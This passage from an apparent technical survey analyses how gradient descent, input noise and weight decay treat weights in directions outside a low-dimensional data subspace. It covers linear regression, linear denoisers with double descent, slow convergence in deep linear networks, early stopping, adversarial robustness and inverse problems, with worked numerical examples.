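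*On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies* (Hagiwara, 2022) analyses linear regression on the original samples together with K noisy copies of each. If training redraws the noise at every pass, the average update includes the penalty at K/(K + 1) of full strength, since one input in every K + 1 is clean. This calculation fails if the noise is drawn only once, because the weights come to depend on that particular noise. In Hagiwara's experiments, the two procedures behaved similarly when there were more samples than weights, but the model overfitted the fixed noise when there were fewer.

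A compromise is to make ℓ fixed noisy copies of each clean sample. The typical off-subspace weight then falls to τ/(σ√(Nℓ)), provided that Nℓ is much larger than d. This takes more computation because training has to present many more samples to average over the noise, as Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) noted in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*. It also requires clean inputs. If the noise comes from a sensor, each measurement contains a single draw, and only more measurements help.

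### Noise in every direction

Someone who does not know the data subspace cannot restrict the noise to off-subspace directions. Adding it everywhere also distorts the fit on the subspace. Suppose that a one-dimensional input x has mean square v, the target is ax, and the model sees x + σε. With unlimited data, the fitted slope is

E[(x + σε)ax] / E[(x + σε)^2] = a · v/(v + σ^2).

For v = 1, noise at level 0.1 lowers the slope by 1 per cent, and noise at level 1 halves it. Bishop's penalty gives the same result because it now also applies to the on-subspace weight.

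Noise on the subspace also makes the off-subspace weight larger. The model cannot recover x from x + σε, so part of the target stays unexplained even when the target is exactly linear. This unexplained part has variance a^2 vσ^2/(v + σ^2), which adds a^2 v/((v + σ^2)N) to the expected square of w_y in each off-subspace direction. As σ approaches zero, this contribution tends to a^2/N, not zero. The table applies these formulas to the target x + 0.1 sin(πx), with x uniform between -1 and 1 and 10,000 samples.

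| Noise level σ | Fitted slope relative to the correct one | Typical w_y, noise in both directions | Typical w_y, noise off the subspace only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.012 | 0.0044 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.0083 | 0.0009 |

He and colleagues call this a trade-off between accuracy and stability. Under their general bound, the squared error on the subspace can rise in proportion to σ^2, while the squared stability error falls as 1/(σ^2 N). A linear network does better than this when the noise is weak, because its slope is wrong by a fraction of about σ^2/v, so the squared error rises only as σ^4. In the table, raising σ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the slope by 3 per cent and cuts w_y to about a quarter. Raising σ to 0.5 reduces the slope by another 40 per cent but lowers w_y only a little further.

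The reduced slope is a defect only if later inputs are clean. If they contain the same noise, it gives the smallest average error, because a steeper slope would pass on too much of the noise.

### Denoising with about as many samples as dimensions

*Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia, 2023) studies linear denoisers, which try to recover clean inputs from noisy ones, when N is comparable with d. The estimates above do not hold in this case because they need N to be much larger than d.

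In their setting, the clean training inputs are the columns of a matrix X of rank s, and the learner sees X + A, where every entry of A is noise of variance σ^2. The clean inputs need not be random or independent. The s non-zero singular values of X, θ_1, ..., θ_s, measure how strongly the training data cover each direction of the subspace. The denoiser W is the minimum-norm solution for predicting X from X + A.

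When N < d, the noisy inputs still leave d - N directions uncovered, and the trained network still depends on its initial weights in those directions. With d = 1,000, a data subspace of dimension s = 10 and N = 500 noisy inputs, noise reduces the number of uncovered directions from 990 to 500. Kausik and colleagues avoid this remaining dependence by analysing the minimum-norm solution directly.

Let z_i be the coordinate of a clean test input along the i-th singular direction, σ_t the level of the test noise, and M the larger of N and d. In this notation, their Theorem 1 gives the test error as approximately

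Σ_i (Mσ^2/(θ_i^2 + Mσ^2))^2 · mean(z_i^2) + σ_t^2 · M/|N - d| · Σ_i θ_i^2(θ_i^2 + dσ^2)/(θ_i^2 + Mσ^2)^2.

(For N > d, the last numerator in the paper is 1/(dσ^2), not dσ^2 as in this formula. It has to be dσ^2 because multiplying the data and the noise by the same number leaves W unchanged.) The sum containing mean(z_i^2) is the bias, the error from shrinking the clean signal. The rest is the variance, the test noise that passes through W. For N < d, the leading terms are informative only if the squared singular values grow more slowly than N, because otherwise the neglected terms can be just as large.

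If the training signal is strong, the bias is negligible and the error is about sσ_t^2 · M/|N - d|. The factor M/|N - d| is 2 when N = 0.5d, 10 when N = 0.9d, 11 when N = 1.1d and 2 again when N = 2d. So more training data can make the denoiser much worse before making it better, which is called double descent.

The cause of the peak can be seen in the case of a one-dimensional subspace. When N < d, W fits every sample exactly. One weighted sum of the noisy inputs contains the entire clean signal, and W must map it to that signal. Another N - 1 independent combinations contain only noise, and W must map these to zero. W can therefore respond only to the part of the first sum that lies outside the span of the others. On average, this part has about 1 - N/d of the sum's squared length. As N approaches d, it shrinks towards zero and W has to grow to compensate. Kausik and colleagues explain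 the same effect by noting that the noise penalises W through the matrix AA^T. Some eigenvalues of this matrix are close to zero when N is near d, so the penalty is weakest there.

The same one-dimensional case shows how the large-N estimate breaks down. With v = θ_1^2/N, the mean square of the clean inputs, their formula for N > d implies

‖W P_perp‖^2 ≈ d/(N - d) · v/(v + σ^2).

Summing the estimate for noise in every direction over the off-subspace directions gives almost the same expression, but with N in place of N - d. For d = 1,000 and N = 100,000, the two differ by 1 per cent. For d = 1,000 and N = 1,100, the true squared weight is 11 times the estimate.

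### Overfitting, tuned noise and extra copies

Kausik and colleagues compare W with the map that minimises the training loss averaged over all draws of the noise, to measure how much error comes from fitting one particular draw. If the signal is strong enough, the relative excess error tends to d/(N - d) for N > d as N and d grow in fixed proportion. Fitting one draw therefore doubles the error when there are twice as many samples as dimensions, and adds 10 per cent when there are 11 times as many. For N < d the limit is N/(d - N), possibly plus a constant if the squared singular values grow as fast as N. Overfitting is thus tempered at any fixed ratio, and becomes benign only when N/d is very large or, if the squared singular values grow more slowly than N, very small.

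Choosing the best training noise level for each N does not remove the peak. Adding noisy copies of the same images increases N, which moves the denoiser away from the peak if N already exceeds d, but if N is smaller, the first few copies move it closer. For colour images with 3,072 values each, training on three noisy copies of each of 1,000 images would give N = 3,000, almost exactly at the peak.

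Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, found the corresponding shift in a model that passes inputs through fixed random nonlinear features and trains only the output weights. With ℓ noisy copies per sample, the peak moved from one feature per sample to ℓ features per sample, where the number of weights equals the number of noisy inputs. The noise becomes equivalent to a penalty on the weights only as ℓ tends to infinity, though 180 copies were close to this limit in one simulation. Their analysis depends on an unproved conjecture, which their simulations support.

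### Different test data

The test inputs enter the error formula only through the bias, so a denoiser has the same variance, including the peak, on any two test sets that lie in the same subspace and have the same noise. Kausik and colleagues bound the difference in error by the differences between the two sets' means and covariances, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the training signal gets stronger.

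Clean inputs with structure outside the subspace raise a different problem. A denoiser should return the whole clean input, so the correct map is the identity, and a zero off-subspace weight wrongly removes that structure. W cannot separate it from noise. If a clean test input gains an off-subspace part e, the denoiser's error changes by (I - W)e. The paper bounds the change in the root of the test error by the size of this displacement times the largest singular value of W + I, but for large displacements the bound does not determine the shape of the error curve.

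To test the predictions on real data, the researchers projected small photographs from CIFAR onto their first 25, 50, 100 or 150 principal components and trained on the projected images. They tested on 2,500 images each from CIFAR, another photograph collection (STL10) and a set of house numbers (SVHN), all projected onto the same subspace. Averaged over at least 200 trials, the measured errors differed from the predictions by less than 1 per cent. The peak at N = d appeared for all three test sets.

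The projection makes the data satisfy the theory's assumption exactly, so these tests mainly check the random-matrix approximation and the treatment of shifted data. When the researchers did not project the test images, the predictions differed noticeably from the measurements, although the curves had similar shapes. Real images are only approximately low-dimensional, and the part outside the subspace adds error that the formula omits.

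### Bottlenecks and skip connections

Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections on the Generalization*, extend the analysis to two-layer linear denoisers with h hidden units, where h can be smaller than s. They study the smallest end-to-end map that minimises the training loss when N < d. This map recovers only the h strongest directions of the clean data. Each omitted direction adds its full signal to the bias, and each retained direction adds a variance term with the factor d/(d - N). The peak therefore remains even when the bottleneck is too narrow to fit the training data exactly.

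A skip connection adds the input directly to the output, so the two layers only have to learn the negative of the noise. In the resulting formula, the term that grows near N = d is smaller by a factor of order d, and the peak largely disappears. But most of the noise passes through, because h hidden units can cancel it in at most h directions. The leading error is σ_t^2(d - h). For d = 3,000, h = s = 100 and a strong training signal, that is 2,900σ_t^2, compared with 200σ_t^2 for the network without a skip connection at N = 1,500. The skip connection gives the lower error only when N is within about 3.5 per cent of d.

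## Noise off the subspace: how long gradient descent takes

Weak noise off the subspace gives the loss a single minimum, but it also produces only a weak gradient towards it. Linear regression shows the effect most simply. If N is large and w_y* is the best-fitting off-subspace weight, gradient flow gives

dw_y/dt = -σ^2 (w_y - w_y*),

w_y(t) = w_y* + e^(-σ^2 t) (w_y(0) - w_y*).

Along a direction within the subspace where the inputs have variance 1, the error shrinks as e^(-t). For σ = 0.05, σ^2 is 0.0025, so the off-subspace error decays 400 times more slowly.

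A larger step size cannot make up the difference, because the same step size applies to every direction and training diverges if it exceeds 2 divided by the largest variance. In the two-input example with target x, noise at σ = 0.05, a step size of 0.5 and initial weights (0, 3), the weights after ten steps are (0.999, 2.96). The first weight comes within 1 per cent of its target in seven steps, while the second takes about 3,700 steps to lose 99 per cent of its initial value. This slow decay is hard to detect from the loss, which falls from 0.51 to 0.011 in the first ten steps because an off-subspace weight of 2.96 adds only σ^2 w_y^2/2 to it.

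### A fast approach and a slow drift

Training a deep network with balanced weights has the same two stages, which Theorem 2.2 of He and colleagues describes for noise levels well above 1/√N. Only one point on the noise-free line of best-fitting maps remains a minimum, but near that point the flow moves at a rate of order σ^2 in d - s directions. The network therefore approaches the line quickly and then drifts along it over a time of order 1/σ^2.

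Their calculation also shows how depth enters. Suppose the subspace has one dimension, the clean inputs have mean square v and w_y* is close to zero. Near the minimum, the two errors then decay at the rates

on the subspace: L v ‖w*‖^(2 - 2/L),

off the subspace: σ^2 ‖w*‖^(2 - 2/L).

The factor L appears only in the first rate, because the later layers help correct errors along w* but not errors orthogonal to it. Depth therefore widens the gap between the two rates. With v = 1 and σ = 0.05, the first rate is 400 times the second in linear regression and 2,000 times the second in a five-layer network. The faster rate also limits the step size, so the deeper network needs more steps to correct the errors orthogonal to w*.

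The drift has a simple description in terms of the frozen block, which follows from the chain rule but is not in the paper. Let B = W_L...W_2 be the product of the later layers. For very large N,

d(W_1 P_perp)/dt = -σ^2 B^T B W_1 P_perp.

Noise off the subspace shrinks the first-layer weights that would stay fixed on noise-free data, at a speed that depends on both σ^2 and the size of the later layers. For balanced weights and one output, the ratio that stays constant on noise-free data shrinks at the relative rate σ^2 ‖w‖^(2 - 2/L). This rate holds along the whole path, not just near the minimum.

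He and colleagues checked the time scale by solving the flow equation numerically for inputs with two directions on the subspace and one off it. The slowest rate scaled as σ^2 as long as σ was well above 1/√N. The time w_y took to come within a millionth of its final value grew as 1/σ^2.

### A second delay near the zero map

Deep networks can also stall for a reason unrelated to noise, the slow flow near the zero map. There the end-to-end map moves at a speed of at most a constant times ‖w‖^(2 - 2/L). If its length is ε, moving a distance of ε/2 therefore takes a time of at least

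C ε^(2/L - 1),

which is the content of Theorem 2.3 of the same paper. For ε = 0.001, the power of ε equals 1 at depth 2, 32 at depth 4 and 251 at depth 10.

Training can also carry a network from a distant start towards the origin, as in the noise-free example that started at (-2, 1). In the paper's example with noise, a ten-layer network started from the same point, with N = 10,000, σ = 0.05, inputs x uniform between -1 and 1, and the target π sin(πx). The best-fitting w_x is 3, so w_x had to change sign. The weights moved towards the origin and stayed there for about 60,000 iterations. After they escaped, w_x soon came close to its final value, but w_y took another long period to converge.

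We can predict how close the path comes to zero from the ratio that stays constant in the noise-free case, because the noise is too weak to matter over this stretch. The ratio k is 0.485 at the start. When w_x passes through zero, ‖w‖ equals k^10, or about 0.0007.

It also predicts the length of the delay. Near the origin the gradient of the regression loss is almost constant, and here its length is 1. The ratio fixes ‖w‖ for every direction of w, so one can integrate over the angle θ between w and the target direction:

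delay ≈ k^(-(L - 2)) ∫ sin^(L-3) θ dθ, with θ running from 0 to π.

For this run, the result is 328 × 0.914, or 300 units of time. He and colleagues give a time step of 0.005 for another simulation of the same equation. If they used it here too, 300 units correspond to 60,000 iterations, the number they observed. From the same starting point, the formula gives a delay of about 10 units at depth 5 and about 570,000 at depth 20.

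The ratio also implies that w_y returns from near zero to about 1.4 as w_x approaches 3, so passing near the origin does not remove the off-subspace weight. The excess over the best-fitting value then decays with a time constant of roughly 50 units, or 10,000 iterations. In this run, the stall near zero lasted several times longer than this time constant.

### Full batches and minibatches

Another experiment in the paper trains the weight matrices directly instead of solving the equation for the end-to-end map. The network has six layers, with ten units in each hidden layer. The 4,000 inputs have three directions on the subspace and two off it, with σ = 0.05. The target is twice the sum of the three on-subspace coordinates plus a small sine term for each.

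For full-batch gradient descent, the researchers gave all the weights within a layer the same value and chose these values so that the map started with length 2^(-6), which gives each balanced layer size 1/2. The network stalled near the origin for a while. After it escaped, w_x converged quickly, but w_y converged very slowly.

The network still went through the slow stage despite its small initialization. Because the ratio is constant, ‖w_y‖ should grow from 0.01 to about 0.95 while the network fits w_x. At the initial step size of 0.0025, the excess would then take about 18,000 steps to fall to 37 per cent of that value. The step size also decreased during training to a hundredth of its initial value, so the decay would take even more steps.

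The minibatch run used batches of 50 and random initial weights on a standard scale. It had no obvious stall near the origin, but w_y again converged slowly. The two runs differed in both batch size and initial weights, so we cannot tell which difference prevented the stall.

He et al. also argue that minibatches might speed up the slow stage. They treat each minibatch step as a step of the flow for a very small data set, and prove that the slow rates for such a data set are at most of order σ. This bound permits rates faster than σ^2. They add that minibatches will not always avoid slow convergence.

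This is weak support, because the rate may be below an upper limit of order σ. In linear regression it cannot reach that limit, because the smallest eigenvalue of any minibatch's input correlation matrix is at most σ^2 times the mean square of ε in that minibatch. Different minibatches also pull w_y towards different values. If each minibatch is drawn independently at random, the average minibatch gradient equals the full gradient, so in linear regression the expected weights follow exactly the full-batch path.

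Minibatches save computation because one pass through 4,000 samples in batches of 50 allows 80 steps instead of one. The number of steps still has to grow as 1/σ^2.

### When to stop early

Whether the slow stage is worth completing depends on where it leads. Suppose that the correct off-subspace weight is zero. In linear regression, training moves each off-subspace coefficient from its initial size, a, towards a best-fitting value that chance correlations make typically about b = τ/(σ√N), where τ is again the standard deviation of what a linear map leaves unexplained. With p = e^(-σ^2 t), the expected square after time t is

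p^2 a^2 + (1 - p)^2 b^2,

which is lowest at p = b^2/(a^2 + b^2). If b is much larger than a, one should stop before w_y has moved noticeably. If b is much smaller, one should train to the end.

Stopping early helps in the earlier example with 100 samples and σ = 0.001, where b is 4.4. An off-subspace weight that starts at 0.1 has hardly changed after 1,000 units of time, but it would eventually become about 44 times as large. He and colleagues recommend early stopping when σ√N is small and the target is not close to linear. Slow convergence then helps because it leaves plenty of time to fit w_x and stop.

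Early stopping is inadvisable when σ√N is large and the target is nearly linear. The example that began at (0, 3) is such a case because its best-fitting w_y is zero, and stopping after ten steps leaves w_y close to its initial value.

In a deep network, early stopping keeps the weight that the fast stage produced, which can be much larger than the initial weight. In the six-layer experiment, ‖w_y‖ starts at 0.01, and stopping as soon as w_x has converged would leave it near 0.95. The best-fitting value is typically about 0.03.

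### Targets that depend on the weak directions

In the cases so far, the correct off-subspace weight has been zero, and slow training has left too much of the initial weight in place. If the target does depend on the low-variance directions, the network instead takes a long time to learn that dependence.

Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, analyse this case for two-layer linear networks with small initial weights. Their inputs have a large variance along one direction, the spike, and the same smaller variance along every other direction. The target is a linear map β^T x with ‖β‖ = 1, and A is the cosine of the angle between β and the spike.

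Training has two phases. In the first, the network grows along Σβ, the correlation between inputs and output, where Σ is the input covariance matrix. This direction leans towards the spike, because a high-variance input correlates strongly with the output even if its true coefficient is modest. Growth follows an S-shaped curve and causes a sharp drop in the loss. In the second phase, the network corrects its direction from Σβ to β by growing along v_2, the direction orthogonal to Σβ in the plane spanned by Σβ and β.

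Watanabe and colleagues prove that the second phase takes at most a time of order 1/λ_2, where λ_2 is the variance of the inputs along v_2. The proof assumes that the component along Σβ stays at or above its final value during the phase. Their simulation closely followed the two-variable equations behind the result. It used 30 input dimensions, 50 hidden units, 10,000 samples and a spike variance 21 times that of the other directions.

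The spike can represent a one-dimensional data subspace with variance 1, and the remaining directions can represent noise with variance σ^2. If σ = 0.05 and the target gives equal weight to the spike and one noise direction, their formula gives λ_2 = 0.0025. The second phase then has the same 1/σ^2 time scale as the drift in He and colleagues' networks.

There is no second phase when β lies entirely along the spike (A = 1) or is orthogonal to it (A = 0). When A = 1, the correct off-subspace weight is zero, and a network that starts with small weights never acquires a large off-subspace weight that it would have to unlearn. But the result assumes very small initial weights and unlimited samples, so it excludes the large frozen blocks and the chance correlations that cause problems elsewhere. It also covers only two-layer networks.

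In *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, first circulated in 2024, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that unfinished learning in the slow, low-variance directions makes image classifiers vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to cause errors. In their model, the high-variance features separate most examples of two classes but overlap for a fraction ν of them. The low-variance features also carry information about the class, so a good classifier needs both.

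They analyse logistic regression and a two-layer linear network whose layers take turns being updated. Let σ_on and σ_off be the standard deviations of the two kinds of feature. To bring the weights within a distance δ of their best values, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to

log(1/δ) for the high-variance features,

(σ_on/σ_off)^2 log(1/δ) for the low-variance features.

The reason, as in regression, is that the high-variance features limit the step size for all the weights. With σ_on = 1 and σ_off = 0.05, the second number is again 400 times the first.

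A classifier can have a small loss whether or not it has learned the slow features. Learning only the high-variance features quickly reduces the loss to order ν log 2, because the classifier has to guess only where the classes overlap, and an even guess between two classes has a loss of log 2. If ν is 0.01, the loss is then about 0.007, and only further improvement depends on the slow features. If the classes do not overlap at all, the high-variance features are enough for both a low loss and a robust classifier.

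As a remedy, they propose a second-order optimiser, which rescales the gradient by the inverse of the loss's curvature and so takes longer steps in flat directions. For image classifiers, they combined Adam with K-FAC, an approximation that makes this rescaling practical to compute. They trained convolutional networks for 1,000 passes through MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar data set of clothing images, without any adversarial examples. The training loss was close to zero after about ten passes, but accuracy under attack kept rising for much longer, and it rose faster with K-FAC.

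With K-FAC, accuracy under attack reached about 80 per cent on MNIST and 40 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, for attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Haldar and colleagues cite an earlier result of 3.5 per cent for ordinary training on MNIST at the same attack strength. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with Adam alone gave about 60 per cent accuracy under attack, for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. They compare this with published figures of 0 per cent for ordinary training and 47 per cent for a network trained on adversarial examples.

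These gains are surprisingly large, and the attack may explain part of them. It uses the gradient of the loss to find errors, and this gradient can become too small to be useful once a network has trained for a long time and is extremely confident. The CIFAR-10 attack also took only four steps. Attacks that do not depend on this gradient would be a better test. Factors other than slow convergence also affect robustness, since networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, did not become more robust with longer training.

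A second-order method would also remove the delay in linear regression. Newton's method, which uses the exact curvature, reaches the best-fitting map in one step at any σ above zero if the noisy inputs span the whole space. This helps when the best-fitting off-subspace weight is close to the correct one. But in the example with 100 samples and σ = 0.001, that step would take the off-subspace weight straight to its large final value, with no slow stage during which training could be stopped early.

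## Weight decay: recovering signals that lie in an unknown subspace

Noise in off-subspace directions shrinks the frozen block, but only slowly when the noise is weak. Weight decay shrinks it even on noise-free data. It adds the penalty (λ/2) Σ_l ‖W_l‖^2 to the loss, where λ now stands for the strength of the decay. A gradient step on the first layer becomes

W_1 ← (1 - ηλ) W_1 - η (W_L...W_2)^T G,

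where G is again the matrix that combines the residuals with the training inputs. Since G P_perp = 0, multiplying the update by P_perp leaves only its first term. After t steps,

W_1(t) P_perp = (1 - ηλ)^t W_1(0) P_perp.

The block keeps its initial value unless weight decay is used, in which case it shrinks by the same fraction at every step, whatever the depth, width, targets or batch size. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001 the fraction is one ten-thousandth, so a thousandfold reduction takes about 69,000 steps. With the same η, linear regression in the two-input example, starting from zero, takes 44 steps to bring the on-subspace weight within 1 per cent of its target.

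The rule also limits where training can end. At any stationary point the gradient is zero, so λ W_1 P_perp = 0. The frozen block is therefore zero, and so is the off-subspace weight. This holds at saddle points and poor local minima as well as at global minimisers. In *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025) prove it for global minimisers by showing instead that deleting a nonzero frozen block lowers the penalty without changing the outputs on the training data.

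Before training gets that far, the later layers also matter, because they multiply whatever remains of the block. For balanced weights and one output, gradient flow with decay turns the constant ratio of the noise-free case into

‖w_y‖ / ‖w‖^(1 - 1/L) = k e^(-λt).

A five-layer network that starts at (0.1, 0.1) in the two-input example still raises its off-subspace weight to about 0.5 while it fits the data. With the step size and decay above, this weight then falls to about 0.0005 after 69,000 steps. This decay does not slow down when the later layers are small, whereas the shrinkage caused by off-subspace noise does.

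Weight decay also causes a small error on the data subspace, because it pulls the weights away from the values that best fit the data. In this example w_x ends about λ below its target of 1, at any depth.

Optimisers that rescale each coordinate separately do not follow the exact rule. One example is AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) states that if the gradients of a weight matrix stay in a fixed subspace, weights trained with AdamW eventually converge to that subspace from any start. Decay does remove the initial weights, but the rescaled updates can add a new part outside the subspace, as they did for Adam on the single sample (1, 2). For this reason, Ramasinghe and colleagues modify AdamW to use one scaling factor for each row of the matrix.

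### Learning to invert measurements

Laus and colleagues study the inverse problem of reconstructing a signal x with d entries from m linear measurements y = Ax, where m < d. Medical imaging involves problems of this kind. With fewer measurements than unknowns, infinitely many signals match the same y. The problem becomes solvable if all the signals lie in a subspace of dimension s and A maps different signals in that subspace to different measurements. If the subspace were known, the inverse could be written down directly, but the network has to learn it from N examples of measurements paired with their signals.

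The network maps the measurement to the signal, so in this problem m is the input dimension and d is the output dimension. The data subspace is the s-dimensional set of clean measurements, and off-subspace directions also lie in measurement space.

Suppose that every signal is a multiple of (1, 1, 0) and that A records the first and third entries. The clean measurements are then multiples of (1, 0). The network must map (1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), but the data do not determine its output for (0, 1). If a faulty sensor gives (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 0), the reconstruction changes by 0.1 times that output.

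Zero off-subspace weight is desirable here because, as long as new signals come from the same subspace, any part of a measurement orthogonal to the clean measurements must be noise. But if a new signal had a non-zero third entry, the second measurement would carry information that the network would discard.

Let X hold the training signals in its columns and let Y = AX hold their measurements. Training minimises

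(1/2)‖W_L...W_1 Y - X‖^2 + (λ/2) Σ_l ‖W_l‖^2.

For small λ, a global minimiser of this loss reconstructs the training signals accurately and ignores off-subspace noise. Laus and colleagues prove that gradient descent from ordinary random weights gets near such a solution if the network is sufficiently wide. This is not obvious, because the loss is not convex.

### What the theorem requires and guarantees

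The theorem makes two main assumptions. One is that the measurements roughly preserve the lengths of signals in the subspace:

(1 - δ)‖x‖^2 ≤ ‖Ax‖^2 ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖^2,

with δ = 0.1 in the formal version. The other concerns the initial weights, which are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/m in the first layer and 1/h in the others, where h is the hidden width. This is a standard choice in practice, and it is not a small start. The initial map stretches a typical measurement by a factor of about √(d/m).

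The remaining conditions depend on the singular values of X. Let κ be the ratio of the largest, σ_max(X), to the smallest non-zero one, σ_min(X). Let sr(X), the stable rank, be the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, which lies between 1 and s. The width must be at least a constant times d · sr(X) times a polynomial in L and κ. The decay is

λ = γ σ_min^2(X) √(m/d),

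where the user chooses γ between 0 and 1 to set the accuracy.

The paper's informal theorem prints the step size in a way that looks like m/L multiplied by σ_max^2(X). The formal theorem and the proof sketch show that the square belongs in the denominator:

η = m / (L σ_max^2(X)).

Scaling confirms this. Doubling the data values makes the squared loss four times as curved, so the step size must be four times smaller. The theorem also allows smaller steps, but training then needs more of them.

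The proof rescales the weights so that every entry starts with variance 1. This leaves the loss unchanged, but gradient descent on the rescaled weights is equivalent to using a step size of η/m in the first layer and η/h in the later ones. In the proof, the frozen block is therefore multiplied by 1 - ηλ/m at each step instead of 1 - ηλ. The guarantee is proved only for these step sizes, not for a common step size across all layers.

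With high probability over the initial weights, training then goes as follows. At the largest allowed step, the training error ‖WY - X‖ falls by at least a factor of 1 - 1/(32κ^2) per step until it is at most 80γ/L times ‖X‖. It then stays below a constant times γ‖X‖ until step

T = 2m log(h)/(ηλ),

which is the paper's expression after substituting for γ. At step T, the largest singular value of the off-subspace weight is at most h^(-C) for some positive constant C.

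This last bound improves with width because wider networks are trained for longer. T grows with log(h), and over T steps the frozen block shrinks by a factor of about h^2. Laus and colleagues present width as a way to reduce the off-subspace weight, but a wider network stopped at the same step as a narrower one would have lost the same fraction of its block.

### A fast fit followed by slow forgetting

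For the first phase, the proof tracks the training error, the singular values of the layer products, and the distance of each layer from its decayed initial value. While the singular values stay close to their starting values, the gradient is large enough to shrink the error geometrically. The errors therefore have a finite sum, which limits how far each layer can move. In a wide network this distance is small compared with the size of the random layer, so the singular values cannot change much and the same argument applies at the next step.

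In the second phase, the error may stop falling, but it provably stays below 80γ until step T. At each step, the gradient multiplies the error by at most 1 - ησ_min^2(X)/(16m), while decay adds at most (5ηλ/2m)√(d/m)‖X‖. These two effects balance at a relative error of 40γ. Meanwhile, the frozen block keeps shrinking. Its largest singular value starts at order √(h/m) in the original scaling, and the later layers multiply it by at most 9/7. After the reduction by a factor of h^2, the off-subspace weight is at most of order h^(-3/2).

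The phases differ greatly in length. For example, with three layers, h = 1,000, d = 64, m = 32, λ = 0.0001 and all the non-zero singular values of X equal to 1, the first phase takes at most about 220 steps at the largest step size if the width is sufficient, while T is about 414,000. The bound on the relative training error in the second phase is 1.1 per cent. Halving λ would halve this bound and double T.

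The theorem does not describe a network at a stationary point. The later layers decay at the much slower rate ηλ/h, so in a sufficiently wide network they still have nearly their initial singular values at step T. The theorem also does not cover what happens after T.

### Noise in the test measurements

Suppose that a test measurement is Ax plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every entry, on and off the data subspace alike. The training measurements are still clean. For signals of moderate length, the reconstruction error after training with decay is at most a constant times

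γκ√sr(X) + h^(-C) + σ√s.

The first two terms come from imperfect training and can be made small. The last term is the part of the noise that lies in the data subspace, which the network cannot separate from the signal.

Without decay, the first layer keeps its frozen block, and the later layers of a wide network move too little to cancel it. Once the relative training error has fallen to β, the test error is at least a constant times

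σ(√(d(m - s)/m) - √s) - βκ√sr(X)‖y‖.

The last term vanishes as the fit improves. With d = 200, m = 100 and s = 5, and ignoring the unknown constants, the leading terms are 2.2σ with weight decay and 11.5σ without it.

The error can also be estimated directly, without the constants. For a random Gaussian A, noise within the data subspace produces a root-mean-square error of about 2.3σ. If the off-subspace weight keeps its initial size, the other 95 noise directions produce an error of about 13.8σ. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, giving a total of 14.0σ. Ideal training with decay would therefore reduce the error from 14.0σ to about 2.3σ, a factor of six. The paper's lower bound is smaller than 14.0σ because it subtracts the error from noise within the subspace instead of adding its square.

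Laus and colleagues trained a five-layer linear network with these dimensions and 400 units in each hidden layer. Weight decay made it considerably more robust to Gaussian noise. They saw the same effect in a ReLU network trained on signals from several subspaces.

### Subspace dimension, depth and strength of decay

The other experiments with linear networks use 1,000 samples, a random Gaussian A, signals with equal singular values and a step size of 0.1. The researchers tested subspace dimensions s of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with m = 128, d = 256, h = 512 and λ = 0.001, and took the median of ten runs for each. The training errors were almost identical. The off-subspace errors fell at the same rate for every s and differed only by a constant offset on the plot. The exact rule predicts a common rate for the frozen block because the block's decay factor does not depend on s.

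These networks were outside the range that the theorem appears to cover. At s = 32, d · sr(X) is 8,192, which is 16 times the hidden width. The formal theorem also requires λ to be at most Lσ_min^2(X)/14,000. If the singular values are 1, λ = 0.001 satisfies this only in networks with 14 or more layers. The theorem's conditions are probably much stricter than necessary.

In the depth experiment, s = 4, m = 32, d = 64, h = 1,000 and λ = 0.0001. At every depth, the relative training error first dropped to a similar level, then rose and settled at about 20λ, or 0.2 per cent, well below the 1.1 per cent that the proof allows. Deeper networks ended with a clearly smaller off-subspace error, an effect the theorem does not explain.

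The following argument, which is not in the paper, offers a possible reason. In a wide random network, an off-subspace input produces hidden values nearly orthogonal to those of the training inputs. The later layers receive almost no gradient in these hidden directions, so weight decay shrinks the later layers' weights along them too. If all layers have the same step size, the off-subspace weight falls roughly as (1 - ηλ)^(Lt). At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, a thousandfold reduction takes about 230,000 steps with three layers, compared with 690,000 for the first layer alone. The proof does not capture this speedup because its rescaling makes decay in the later layers negligible. The speedup would also disappear in a balanced one-output network, where all hidden values lie along a single direction that the network needs to fit the data.

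The last experiment varied λ in three-layer networks of the same dimensions. Stronger decay reduced the off-subspace error faster but left a larger training error, about 10λ. One could start with strong decay and weaken it later, but the theorem assumes a constant λ.

### Data that are only nearly low-rank

The most serious limitation is that the result is uninformative for data with a few strong directions and many weak ones. Real measurements usually look like this, because sensor noise or fine detail gives every direction some variance. The smallest non-zero singular value of X is then tiny and κ is very large. The required width grows with a power of κ, T grows as κ^2, and the permitted λ shrinks with σ_min^2(X). Laus and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but think it plausible that training would quickly find a good approximation for the strong part of the data.

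Linear regression suggests what to expect. Let the inputs have noise of level σ off the subspace, and average the loss over the samples. With decay, each off-subspace coefficient ends at about

σ^2/(σ^2 + λ)

times its best-fitting value. In the earlier example with 100 samples and σ = 0.001, the best fit had a typical off-subspace weight of 4.4, caused by chance correlations. A decay of λ = 0.001 reduces this to 0.0044 and shortens the time constant from a million units to about a thousand. The cost on the subspace is only 0.3 per cent of the slope. So weight decay solves the problem of very weak noise at little expense, at least in regression.

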